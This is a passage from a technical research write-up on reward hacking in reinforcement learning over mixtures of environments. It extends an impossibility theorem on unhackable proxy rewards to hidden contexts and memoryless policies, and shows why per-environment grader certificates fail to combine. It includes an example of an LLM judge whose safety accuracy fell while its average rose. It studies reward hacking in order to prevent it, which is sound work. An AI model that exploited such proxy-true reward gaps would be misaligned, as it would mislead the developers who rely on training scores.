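None of this changes the objective. Lidayan and colleagues show that a policy's return in the Bayes-adaptive MDP equals the mixture return J(π), its expected return in an environment drawn from the prior. They also use this MDP to design bonus rewards that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

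Beck and colleagues include past rewards in the history, since a policy may have no other way to learn about a hidden reward function. But hackability involves two reward functions, the proxy and the true one. If the history records whichever reward the policy receives, switching from the proxy to the true reward also changes what the policy can observe. To compare both returns on the same set of policies, we have to fix the observations first, for example by letting the policy see the proxy reward in both cases.

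*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) shows that a policy can act optimally from the current state and its belief about the task, without remembering the whole history. In the two houses, one bit recording whether a push has failed is enough to earn 2.28. This suggests using policies with limited memory as a middle ground between memoryless and history-dependent ones. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) studies such policies, which adapt to new tasks with a fixed amount of memory.

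The Bayes-adaptive MDP can be far larger than the environments it combines. Each house has only two states, but the robot can be in the hall with a belief of 1/2, 1/6, 1/26, 1/126 and so on without end. If episodes have a maximum length and there are finitely many observations and actions, the number of histories is finite. *ContraBAR* (2023) explains that one can then find the optimal policy by working backwards through every history. But the number of histories generally grows exponentially with episode length. Zintgraf and colleagues call exact solutions "hopelessly intractable for most interesting problems" and instead train a neural network to approximate the belief.

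### When training covers only a sample of the contexts

A policy often meets contexts that were not in its training data. Suppose the robot has trained at 200 out of thousands of houses, and the address determines the type of door. At a new house the robot can read the address, so formally nothing is hidden, but it can't tell whether the door is stiff or locked because it has never seen that address. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that this uncertainty has the same effect as a hidden context.

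They illustrate the problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters to feed them. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. With enough training, it can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favors the map. But it may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking works better in new zoos, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

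Ghosh and colleagues model this as an "epistemic POMDP", defined by the tuple (Sᵖᵒ, Oᵖᵒ, A, Tᵖᵒ, rᵖᵒ, ρᵖᵒ, γ). Each state in Sᵖᵒ is a pair (M, s), where M is an MDP that might be the true one and s is its current state. The policy observes only s, so the observation set Oᵖᵒ is S, the state set of the MDPs. Under the starting distribution ρᵖᵒ, M is drawn from the posterior P(M | D), where D is the evidence from training, and then a starting state is drawn for M. The transition probabilities Tᵖᵒ and rewards rᵖᵒ are those of M, which stays fixed for the whole episode.

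They prove in Proposition 5.1 that if the true MDP is drawn from the prior P(M), a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. This holds because, given the evidence D, the true MDP has the distribution P(M | D), which is the distribution the epistemic POMDP samples from. The result therefore depends on having the right prior, which is a strong assumption for a complicated set of tasks.

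Each M in this model is a complete contextual MDP with all its addresses, not a single house. One candidate may have a stiff door at the new address while another has a locked one. If the evidence supports both equally, the robot faces the same decision as in the example with two equally likely houses, so it should again push once and then sweep.

In meta-reinforcement learning, the probabilities describe a real distribution of tasks, but in the epistemic POMDP there is one true MDP, and the probabilities describe only what the learner doesn't know. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which applies the epistemic POMDP to learning from recorded data, emphasizes this difference.

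Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game based on 10,000 training images of clothing. The policy sees an image and guesses its label. If the guess is wrong, it loses 1 point and tries again with the same image, for up to 20 guesses. A standard algorithm learned to guess the same label every time it saw a given image. On a new image, the policy was either right immediately or repeated the same mistake until it ran out of guesses. Two modified policies did just as well in training and better on new images. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

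A policy with memory does best by guessing the labels in order, from most to least likely. The best memoryless policy chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. Suppose an image is a shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1. The best memoryless policy guesses "shirt" 75% of the time and makes about 0.6 mistakes on average. Guessing "shirt" first and then "coat" averages 0.1 mistakes. Always guessing "shirt" averages 2, because one time in ten the image is a coat and the policy uses up all 20 guesses.

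A policy can be optimal in most of the possible environments and still have a poor average reward. In one construction from Ghosh and colleagues, an action earns 1 per step in nearly every environment but loses a large amount in the rest. If it loses 199 per step in 1% of environments, always choosing it gives an average reward of −1 per step. A policy that chooses between this action and a harmless one with equal probability loses half as much.

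The best memoryless policy can even consist of actions that are suboptimal in every environment. Suppose there are two equally likely environments. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third always gives 0. A memoryless policy should always choose the third action, although it is not the best action in either environment. A policy that can see and remember its rewards should try one of the risky actions once to learn which environment it is in, then take whichever action is better there. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected return is −0.5 + 9 = 8.5.

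Since the exact posterior usually can't be computed, Ghosh and colleagues proposed an approximation called LEEP. It trains several policies, each on a different random sample of the training contexts, and penalizes them for diverging from a combined policy. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any individual policy gives it, then rescales these values to sum to 1. This keeps an action available if even one policy gives it a high probability.

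The 2021 tests of LEEP used four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. For each game, four policies were trained on 200 levels, and their combination was tested on the full range of levels. LEEP did better than PPO, a standard algorithm, on three of the games and equally well on the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO got worse on new levels during training and ended up below a random policy, while LEEP did not decline. A similar ensemble without the penalty for disagreement did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so using several policies explains only part of the improvement.

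### Reasoning as adaptation

In 2025, researchers began to apply these models to language-model reasoning. A hard problem is like an unfamiliar environment, and a language model that detects that one approach has failed and tries another is adapting within an episode.

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small search tree to explain why this kind of backtracking could help. The tree has four possible answers, each equally likely to be correct. A policy that acts only on its current position in the tree can't learn from a failed attempt, so its best return is 1/4. A policy that remembers which answers have failed can rule them out one by one and has a return of 1. The gap grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

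This argument needs some care when the policy is a language model. The model's earlier attempts normally remain in its text, so even a policy that acts only on the current text has a record of them. It matters more whether the text also shows that an attempt failed. A model that writes code can often find out by running tests, but a model solving a mathematics problem usually can't consult the answer key.

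Zhang and colleagues also built a training method, BARL, that weights several candidate answers by plausibility and lowers the weight of those that don't fit the rewards so far. On mathematics benchmarks, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, it outperformed GRPO, a standard training algorithm, while using up to 50% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The models receive no reward signal at test time, so the search-tree argument doesn't fully explain this result. Models that backtracked more often were not consistently more accurate, which suggests that the quality of exploration matters more than the amount.

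Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divide a model's output on one problem into a series of episodes, such as successive attempts. They define the model's regret as the gap between its chance of success and the best achievable, summed over the episodes. To reduce this regret, they add a bonus for each episode that makes a correct final answer more likely. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved two to three times as much as with a reward for the final answer alone, and the model used its tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently.

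### The models compared

The table shows which policies each model allows and whether its state space is finite, as Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes. The last column gives the best possible return in the two houses.

| Model | What the policy observes | Resulting policy set | Finite state space? | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual MDP with a visible context | context and current state | memoryless policies that can act differently in each environment | yes, if there are finitely many contexts and states | 2.46 |
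| Hidden-parameter MDP, policy without memory | current state | memoryless policies that use the same rule in every environment | yes, if there are finitely many parameter values and states | 2.13 |
| Bayes-adaptive MDP | current state and history, or current state and belief | history-dependent policies | not in general; yes if episodes have a maximum length and there are finitely many observations and actions | 2.28 |
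| Epistemic POMDP, policy with memory | current state (including any visible context) and history | history-dependent policies | yes for the pairs (M, s), if there are finitely many candidate MDPs and states; not in general once the state includes the history | 2.28, if both types of door are equally likely |

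## Whether the impossibility theorem holds for the combined problem

In a single environment, Theorem 1 shows that the only unhackable proxies on a large policy set are trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The same is true for mixtures of environments, but the proof depends on what the policy observes. If the context is visible, or if policies can use the whole history, the published arguments apply with little change. If the context is hidden and policies have no memory, those arguments fail. A repaired version works, but it covers fewer policy sets.

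### Visible context

When the policy observes the context, the mixture is an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs (c, s) of a context and a state. With finitely many contexts, states and actions, Theorem 1 applies unchanged. It requires every state to be reachable, so we leave out any pair (c, s) where s is unreachable in environment c. It otherwise holds for any transition probabilities, including those where no action can change the context.

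In the combined problem, the returns in the theorem are averages over environments. Two rewards are equivalent only if they rank all policies the same way by these averages, including policies that do better in one environment and worse in another.

Skalse and colleagues showed that comparing only policies within ε of the best return does not avoid the theorem. In a mixture, this restriction also excludes less than it seems to. A policy within ε of the best average can fall short by as much as ε/p in an environment with probability p. With 147 equally likely environments, a policy within 0.01 of the best average could lose 1.47 in one of them. (This is a derivation.)

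### Hidden context, policies with memory

If the context is hidden but policies can use the whole history, we can apply the theorem to the Bayes-adaptive MDP. It has one true reward and one proxy reward for each history and action, provided that the policy observes the same things in both cases. A memoryless policy in this MDP is a history-dependent policy in the mixture. Theorem 1 therefore applies again whenever the number of histories is finite, as it is in episodes of limited length with finitely many observations and actions. (This too is a derivation.)

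The two houses with the stiff and locked kitchen doors illustrate this. Suppose an episode allows at most two actions. The owner values a clean kitchen at 3, but the proxy reward for it is 4. A swept hall is worth 2 under both.

| Plan | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| sweep at once | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| push, then sweep if the door stays shut | 2.28 | 2.68 |
| push, then push again if the door stays shut | 1.42 | 1.89 |
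| push, then sweep with probability 0.4 if the door stays shut, otherwise push again | 1.76 | 2.20 |

The proxy ranks the three deterministic plans correctly, but it ranks the random plan above sweeping at once, while the true reward ranks it below. The proxy is therefore hackable, as the theorem implies for any proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

Without a limit on episode length, there are infinitely many histories, so Theorem 1 no longer applies, but the coin-toss argument still does. That argument requires a history-dependent policy that behaves like a coin toss between two other policies, and in the combined problem this policy has to work without knowing the environment.

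Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, use the fact that such a policy exists when episodes have a fixed length. It produces the same distribution of outcomes as the coin toss in every environment. We can see why from Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot follows policy π with probability λ and policy π′ otherwise. After a given history, the probability that it is following π is

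λw / (λw + (1 − λ)w′),

where w is the product of the probabilities with which π would have chosen the actions in the history, and w′ is the same product for π′. The environment's own probabilities multiply w and w′ equally, so they cancel. A policy can therefore use this formula at every step without knowing which environment it is in. Nothing in the formula depends on when the episode ends, so with discounting the result extends to infinite episodes.

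The theorem then follows from coin tosses by a geometric argument (a derivation). We can plot each policy as a point, with its true return on the horizontal axis and its proxy return on the vertical axis. Coin tosses between two policies fill the line segment between their points, and coin tosses among three policies fill a triangle unless the points lie on one line. From any point inside a triangle, we can move right and down to a policy with a higher true return and a lower proxy return, which is an inversion. So if there are no inversions, all policies lie on one line. If neither reward is trivial, that line rises, so the proxy return is the true return times a positive number, plus a constant.

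This argument works for any policy set that also contains every policy that chooses between two of its members by a coin toss. One example is the set of all history-dependent policies within ε of the best proxy return, so restricting attention to these policies doesn't help either.

### Why the linear proof fails without memory

A memoryless policy can't remember the result of a coin toss. Its visit counts also have a different geometry when the context is hidden.

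*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) describes which visit counts memoryless policies can achieve. In an ordinary MDP, the achievable counts are those that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Partial observation adds polynomial constraints. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022) gives a simple form of these constraints for the case where several hidden states produce the same observation. A mixture is such a case if the policy sees the state but not the context.

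Write x(c, s, a) for the visit count of action a in state s of environment c, and x(c, s) for the total over all actions in that state. The policy has to choose a with the same probability in environments c and c′, so

x(c, s, a) · x(c′, s) = x(c′, s, a) · x(c, s).

Each side of the equation is a product of two visit counts, so the constraint is quadratic. Together, the quadratic and linear constraints describe the achievable counts exactly, as long as every policy has some chance of visiting every state.

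Suppose episodes in the two houses now have no length limit. A robot that always sweeps has a sweep count of 0.5 in each house, because each house comes up half the time. A robot that always pushes has a push count of 0.61 in the house with the stiff door and 5 in the house with the locked door, where it never stops pushing. A robot with counts halfway between these would sweep 0.25 times in each house and push 0.305 times in the first and 2.5 times in the second. To get these counts without memory, it would have to push with probability 0.55 in the first house and 0.91 in the second, which it can't do without knowing which house it is in.

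Skalse and colleagues' proof takes the difference between two policies' visit counts, shrinks it and adds it to the counts of a third policy. The proof relies on the result being the visit counts of some policy, which is true in an ordinary MDP. With a hidden context, the achievable counts form a curved surface, and the result usually lies off it.

The more general proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* avoids some of this linear reasoning but still relies on two properties of ordinary MDPs. First, policies with the same return form a connected set. Second, unless the return is constant, any policy that gives every action a positive probability can be changed slightly in some way that affects the return to first order. Both properties can fail in the two houses. With a true kitchen value of 3, the average return rises until the probability of pushing reaches about 0.60, then falls.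 Pushing with probability 0.5 or about 0.69 gives the same return, 2.118, but every policy in between has a higher return, so the first property fails. The second fails at the peak, where small changes in the probability have no first-order effect on the return.

The paper leaves partially observed problems to future work, and nobody appears to have published an extension since. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which applies a related definition to individual policy updates, also works with fully observed MDPs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests that a result for continuous state spaces might settle the question, because any POMDP can be rewritten as an MDP whose states are beliefs. But a policy that acts on beliefs uses its history, so such a result would not settle the question for memoryless policies.

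### A repair for memoryless policies

The following argument is a derivation. It starts from a theorem of Müller and Montúfar, who proved that a memoryless policy's discounted return is a rational function of its action probabilities even under partial observation. A mixture with a hidden context is a POMDP, so its return is rational too. In the two houses, a robot that pushes with probability q has the true return

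J(q) = ½ · (2 + 0.4q)/(1 − 0.18q) + ½ · (2 − 2q)/(1 − 0.9q).

A rational function that is constant on a small open region is constant everywhere. That fact and continuity are all we need to prove the following:

**If neither reward is trivial on the set of all memoryless policies, and there are no inversions, the two rewards are equivalent.**

Suppose this is false. Then two policies tie under one reward but not the other. Say A and B have the same true return, c, but B has a higher proxy return.

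If a small enough change to A raises its true return, the changed policy has a higher true return than B but still a lower proxy return, which is an inversion. A small enough change to B that lowers its true return also produces an inversion, because the changed policy has a lower true return than A but still a higher proxy return.

For example, policies that push with probability 0.5 and 0.69 have the same true return, but under the proxy that assigns the kitchen a value of 4, the first has a lower proxy return (2.34 against 2.43). Raising the first policy's probability to 0.55 makes its true return higher than the second's (2.123 against 2.117), while its proxy return is still lower (2.37 against 2.43).

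Neither change is possible if A is a local maximum of the true return and B is a local minimum. Müller and Montúfar note that in fully observed MDPs, every critical point of the return is a global optimum under mild conditions, so a local maximum can't have the same return as a local minimum unless the return is constant. Under partial observation there can be suboptimal local maxima, so this case needs a separate argument.

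Because the true return isn't constant, some policies as close as we like to A have true returns below c, and some as close as we like to B have true returns above c. Along a straight line from one of these policies near A to one near B, the true return starts below c and ends above it. Let C be the last point where it crosses from below c to above c. The true return at C is exactly c, and a small step back along the line can lower it, while a small step forward can raise it.

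Since B has a higher proxy return than A, the proxy return of C must be above A's, below B's, or both. If it is above A's, stepping back from C gives a policy with a lower true return than A but a higher proxy return. If it is below B's, stepping forward from C gives a policy with a higher true return than B but a lower proxy return, so there is an inversion in either case.

Policies that tie under the true reward must therefore tie under the proxy, and swapping the two rewards in the argument shows the converse. Since there are no inversions, both rewards must also order the policies that don't tie in the same way, so the rewards are equivalent.

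### Where the repaired theorem applies

Theorem 1 requires only that the policy set contain an open set. This is not enough for memoryless policies with a hidden context. Take the same two kitchen values, 3 and 4, and allow only policies that push with probability at most 0.3, plus the two that push with probability 0.5 and about 0.69. Up to 0.3, both returns rise with the probability of pushing, and the two extra policies do better than all the others under both rewards. The extra policies tie under the true reward but not under the proxy. There is no inversion, yet the rewards are neither trivial nor equivalent. (This counterexample is a derivation.)

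The repair works if the policy set contains an open set and also contains the straight line between any two of its policies. It also works for connected open sets, where we can replace the line with a path of several short lines. Near-optimal policies may form several separate pieces, because a hidden context allows suboptimal local maxima. The argument then covers each piece, but it doesn't compare policies in different pieces.

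Equivalence also implies less for memoryless policies than it did for policies with memory. Suppose the kitchen is truly worth 20 and the proxy pays 30, while sweeping still earns 2 under both. For memoryless policies, both returns rise steadily with the probability of pushing, so the two rewards are equivalent, but neither return is a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant. A robot with memory can sweep at once, or push once or twice before sweeping. These three plans have true returns of 2, 9.08 and 10.28 and proxy returns of 2, 13.08 and 15.00. The three points don't lie on one line, so by the triangle argument the proxy is hackable once the robot has memory.

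The repaired theorem applies without further work to policies with a fixed amount of memory. Bovy and colleagues show that including the memory in the state turns such a policy into a memoryless policy in a larger POMDP.

The argument also extends to some neural networks (again a derivation). It needs a connected set of parameters and a return that is analytic in them, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Like a rational function, an analytic function can't be constant in one region and vary in another. In episodes of limited length, a network built from analytic functions such as tanh and softmax meets these conditions, with its weights as the parameters. Over all settings of the weights, two nontrivial rewards without inversions must then be equivalent. This holds for any number of weights and any policy input, whether the input reveals the environment completely,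 partly or not at all. The proof doesn't cover networks that use ReLU, which is zero for all negative inputs, because their returns can be flat in one region of the weights and vary in another.

### When the policy sees its reward

So far, the policy has observed the same things under both rewards. This can change if the history also records rewards, as in the Bayes-adaptive MDP of Lidayan and colleagues. Replacing the true reward with the proxy then changes the probabilities of future histories and what the policy can infer about its environment, so the two problems differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards.

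The earlier example has two equally likely environments, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One risky action has a reward of 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, the other risky action has these rewards reversed, and the third action always has a reward of 0. Suppose the proxy gives each risky action a reward of −0.5 in both environments, which is the average of that action's true rewards.

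If the policy observes only the proxy reward, it gets no information about which environment it is in. Each risky action then has an average true reward of −0.5, which equals its proxy reward. Every policy's true return therefore equals its proxy return, so the two rewards are equivalent.

If the policy sees the true reward, trying a risky action once and then sticking with the better one still has a true return of 8.5, but its proxy return is −5. Always choosing the third action has a return of 0 under both rewards. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is now hackable, even though the environments and both reward functions are unchanged. A certificate for a mixture must therefore specify what the policy sees during an episode, including any rewards. The example is a derivation.

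We could also let the policy see the true reward when we calculate its true return, and the proxy when we calculate its proxy return. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this comparison, because it holds the transition probabilities fixed. The repaired argument does cover it, as long as both returns are analytic functions of the same policy parameters. But an inversion may then occur simply because the policy had different information in the two cases, which is not what people usually mean by reward hacking.

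Fixing the observations as they are in training avoids this problem. Lidayan and colleagues also fix the observations when they add bonus rewards, but they let the policy see only the original rewards and give the bonuses to the outer training process that improves the policy. They reason that the bonus function is known from the start, so the bonuses shouldn't count as evidence about the environment. This reasoning doesn't hold for every proxy. For example, a grader that runs hidden tests can reveal something about the task that the policy could not have worked out beforehand.

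## Why certificates for separate environments do not add up

Suppose a robot looks after two identical houses and can read the address of the one it is in. In both houses the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0], which ignores the kitchen. We already have a certificate for each house over its eight deterministic policies. But the two houses together are hackable. If the robot cleans both kitchens and nothing else, the true returns of the two houses add up to 2 and the proxy returns to 0. If it cleans one attic and nothing else, both totals are 1. Switching from the kitchens to the attic raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, which is an inversion. (If each house comes up half the time, the mixture's returns are half these totals, so the ranking is the same. This example and the other results about houses are derivations.)

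The certificate for one house relied on there being only one kitchen to neglect. With n houses, the robot can give up n kitchens for one attic, so a proxy gain of 1 can come with a true loss of n − 1. With 147 houses, one for each of Avalon-M1's environments, the loss is 146. The proxy would still be unhackable if a kitchen were worth at most 1/147 of an attic, but inspecting a single house would not show that this condition is needed.

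The same loss can occur near the top of the proxy scale. Suppose the robot cleans everything in all 147 houses except one attic, for a true return of 440 and a proxy return of 293. If it then cleans that attic too but stops cleaning kitchens, its proxy return rises to the maximum of 294, and its true return falls to 294. Inversions also become more common as the number of houses grows. With two houses, 56 of the 2,016 pairs of deterministic plans (just under 3%) are inversions, and the share approaches about 20% as more houses are added.

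Extra houses can replace a coin toss. A deterministic robot in one house can't clean everything with probability one in six, but with six houses it can clean one completely and leave the other five alone. Compared with cleaning all six kitchens, this lowers the total true return from 6 to 3 and raises the proxy from 0 to 2. With enough copies of a house, the average returns can come as close as we like to those of any coin toss, so the triangle argument for history-dependent policies applies here too. Enough copies will produce an inversion unless one of the rewards is trivial or the proxy return in a single house is a positive multiple of the true return plus a constant.

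This doesn't contradict Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues. The robot has finitely many deterministic plans for the whole set of houses, so some interesting unhackable proxy exists for them, but we can't find it by certifying one house and copying the result.

### One unknown number per environment

Certificates over full policy sets are harder to get, and they tell us more. Write J_c(π) for the true return of policy π in environment c and J̃_c(π) for its proxy return. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable over all memoryless policies in c, and neither is trivial. By Theorem 1 they are equivalent. Returns are linear in visit counts, and two linear functions that rank all the achievable visit counts alike can differ only in scale and starting level. So

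J̃_c(π) = a_c J_c(π) + b_c, with a_c > 0.

For example, if each clean room is worth 1, a grader that gives 2 points per clean room plus 5 points for turning up has a_c = 2 and b_c = 5.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the matching result for rewards. Two rewards rank policies the same way exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping, and a redistribution of reward among possible next states that leaves the expected reward unchanged. Potential shaping assigns a number to every state, then adds to each step's reward the next state's discounted number minus the current state's. Over an episode these numbers cancel, except for the starting state's, so shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points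 out. The scaling factor is a_c, and the shift from shaping is b_c.

Now combine the environments, with probability p(c) for each. The true return of the mixture is the sum of p(c)J_c(π), and the proxy return is the sum of p(c)a_cJ_c(π), plus a constant. If the policy can see the context, **the mixture is unhackable exactly when all the a_c are equal**. This is the common-scale condition. (The result is a derivation, as are the other results about mixtures below.)

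One direction is immediate. If every a_c equals the same number a, the proxy return of the mixture is a times its true return plus a constant, so the two returns never rank two policies in opposite orders. This holds for any policy set, whatever its size or shape.

For the other direction, suppose a₁ is larger than a₂. A policy that sees the context can improve in the first environment, adding x to the true return, while getting worse in the second, subtracting y. The true return then changes by x − y and the proxy return by a₁x − a₂y. If y is larger than x but smaller than (a₁/a₂)x, the true return falls while the proxy return rises. Such a change always exists, because returns vary continuously with the action probabilities and neither environment's true reward is trivial. This argument requires the policy to recognize its environment, so it doesn't directly apply when the context is hidden.

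The constants b_c never matter, so a certificate settles every comparison inside its environment and leaves only the scale a_c undetermined. Even with flawless certificates for all 147 environments, 146 independent ratios of these scales remain unknown. Inspecting a single environment cannot reveal them, because each ratio involves two environments.

### Stakes and training weights

Developers may sample environments in different proportions from those that matter to them. A rare kind of task may get extra training because it is hard, for instance. Let q(c) be the training weights and p(c) the weights in the true return. The proxy return is now the sum of q(c)a_cJ_c(π) plus a constant, so the condition becomes

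q(c)a_c = k p(c) for every environment c, with the same positive k.

Suppose a model handles two kinds of task equally often, each with its own grader. A success is truly worth 1 in the first kind and 10 in the second, but both graders give it a reward of 1. Each grader is perfect for its own kind of task, since it rewards success and nothing else. The scales are a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.1.

| Success rates | Proxy return, equal weights | True return | Proxy return, weights 1/11 and 10/11 |
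|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.55 | 4.6 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.55 |

With equal weights, moving from the first row to the second raises the proxy return from 0.55 to 0.75 and lowers the true return from 4.6 to 3.0. A percentage point of success counts equally in both kinds of task in the proxy, but the designer would want ten points in the first kind for each one lost in the second. Any change that gains between one and ten points in the first kind for each point lost in the second is therefore an inversion.

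Sampling the second kind of task ten times as often removes the problem, as the last column shows. Setting the reward for a success there to 10 also works, because only the product of sampling weight and reward scale matters. To make either correction, the developer has to know that the stakes are 1 and 10, and has to update the correction as the training weights change. A trainer that favors environments where scores are changing fastest, as Avalon-M1's did, can satisfy the condition at one point in a run and break it later.

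Differences in reward scale can make joint training concentrate on one task at the expense of another, according to the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020). To prevent this, *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) normalizes the updates so that each task has a similar influence whatever the units of its reward. The survey reports that this significantly improved results on a collection of simulated 3D tasks.

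Normalization removes arbitrary units, but it doesn't determine how much a success in each environment is worth. If two graders give 1 and 1,000 for a success, rescaling both to 1 helps if the successes are equally valuable, but if they are worth 1 and 10, it produces exactly the proxy in the table. Many language-model trainers instead normalize the scores for each prompt, which changes the effective weights again.

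### Environments with a constant proxy

The derivation so far assumes that no reward is trivial. But a constant proxy is unhackable with respect to every true reward, so an environment passes its own test if its grader always gives full marks or always gives zero.

In a mixture, such an environment can cancel the benefit of good proxies elsewhere. Suppose the proxy in the first house is the true reward, [1, 1, 1], while the second house has a constant proxy of 0. If the robot cleans all of the second house and none of the first, the total true return is 3 and the total proxy return is 0. If it cleans only the first house's attic, both totals are 1. Cleaning only the attic has the higher proxy return but the lower true return, which is an inversion, even though the first house's proxy is perfect and the second's is unhackable.

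A constant proxy amounts to a scale of a_c = 0. If p(c) > 0, no finite training weight q(c) can then satisfy q(c)a_c = k p(c) for any positive k, so the developer has to change the grader.

The same problem arises in reverse when the designer doesn't care what happens in a practice environment, but its grader still rewards some behavior more than others. The true reward there is constant, so the pair is again unhackable. In the mixture, however, the policy can earn more proxy reward in the practice environment while doing slightly worse in one the designer cares about. An environment with constant true reward is therefore harmless only if its proxy reward is constant too.

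A grader that gives the same score to everything a model currently produces is harder to spot than one that is constant by definition. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that when all sampled attempts at a prompt receive the same reward, the prompt contributes no gradient under GRPO. The share of such prompts varies widely between tasks. GRPO's objective can also be zero both when every attempt fails and when every attempt succeeds, so its value does not distinguish them. In either case, the grader contributes no gradient to oppose changes that help other tasks.

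### Changes that raise every proxy

These failures all occur because a certificate for environment c covers only changes that raise the proxy return in c. Training on a mixture raises the average proxy return, but it may lower the proxy return in c or leave it unchanged. In the two houses, giving up the second kitchen leaves the second house's proxy return at 0. The true return there can then fall without violating that house's certificate, because a tie in proxy return is not an inversion.

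If the proxy return in c falls, the certificate implies that the true return in c falls or stays the same, because the definition is symmetric.

Separate certificates do still provide one guarantee. Suppose each environment has a certificate that covers both the old policy and the new one. **Then a change of policy that strictly raises the proxy return in every environment does not lower the true return in any of them.** If the true return fell in some environment while the proxy return rose, that would be an inversion, which that environment's certificate rules out.

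The result doesn't require a common scale or agreement about stakes. It holds for any training weights, and the true return of the mixture can't fall either, however the designer weighs the environments. The policy can be a shared network or a large table, as long as the certificates cover its behavior.

The word "strictly" matters for small policy sets, where the true return can fall while the proxy return stays the same. Over full policy sets with non-trivial rewards, it is enough that the proxy return does not fall in any environment, because the true return in each environment is an increasing function of the proxy return. An environment with a constant proxy cannot meet the strict condition, so the result does not apply to it.

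A developer can check this condition by logging the proxy return of each environment separately. Once the certificates exist, the check doesn't require access to the true reward. It can compare any two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), so a temporary dip doesn't matter if every environment has recovered by the later one. If the proxy return rose in 140 environments and fell in seven, the certificates still cover the 140, and the developer knows which seven to examine.

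The logs are noisy. A success rate near 0.5, measured on 100 episodes, has a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.07, so a real fall of three percentage points would be easy to miss. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would also flag about seven of the 147 environments even if none had changed. The developer needs many episodes per environment, drawn from the same distribution of tasks at both checkpoints.

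### If the best policy is unaffected, does it matter?

These inversions are arguably harmless in the long run when the policy sees the context and can behave independently in each environment, because trade-offs between environments then disappear at the optimum. Under those conditions, if each environment's proxy return is a positive multiple of its true return plus a constant, a policy that maximizes the mixture's proxy return also maximizes its true return, even if the multiples differ between environments.

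This is correct, but it doesn't help with constant proxies, under which every behavior in the environment is optimal. It also assumes a fully trained policy with unlimited capacity.

Limited capacity changes the optimum itself. In the earlier tasks with true stakes of 1 and 10, suppose the squares of the two success rates can sum to at most 1. The proxy that gives a reward of 1 for either success is highest when both rates are about 0.71, which gives a true return of about 3.9. The best achievable true return is about 5.0, with success rates of roughly 0.10 and 0.995. Even perfect optimization of the proxy therefore loses more than a fifth of the best achievable true return.

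With enough capacity, the danger comes before training reaches the optimum. Success rates might go from (0.2, 0.9) to (1.0, 0.5) and then to (1.0, 1.0). The final model is ideal, but a developer who stops at the middle point because the average score has risen ships something worse than the starting model.

Training takes such a path only if the environments share parameters. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, write down the effect of one small update on each domain. Let g_c be the gradient of environment c's proxy return, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. In terms of returns, a step of size η on the mixture changes the proxy return of environment c by roughly

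η [ q(c)‖g_c‖² + the sum of q(d) g_c · g_d over all other environments d ].

The first term is the environment's own contribution and is never negative. Each of the other terms is negative when its two gradients conflict, and together they can outweigh the first. If each environment has its own parameters, these cross terms are zero and a small enough gradient step lowers no proxy return, so gradient training doesn't follow the inversions, even though they still exist.

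Suppose one model is trained on two equally weighted environments whose proxy returns have gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1). A step of size 0.01 along the average gradient raises the first environment's proxy return by 0.06 and lowers the second's by 0.01, so the average rises by 0.025. But if the true stakes are 1 and 10, the true return changes by (1 × 0.06 − 10 × 0.01)/2 = −0.02.

Su and colleagues report a real case of this kind. They trained a language model to judge other models' answers, adding mathematics, code and safety in turn. After the mathematics training, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 96.4% on mathematics and from 86.8% to 91.6% on code, but fell from 71.9% to 68.9% on safety. The unweighted average of the three rose by almost four points, so a developer who watched only that average would have seen an improvement and missed the decline in safety. These figures are benchmark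 scores, not training rewards.

The size of the gradients matters as well as their direction. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled several tasks with equal probability and found that simple arithmetic produced squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those of harder mathematics, in effect giving arithmetic a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high. Yet arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. Equal sampling therefore doesn't give tasks equal influence on a shared model, and a task's influence needn't reflect how much it can still improve or how high its stakes are.

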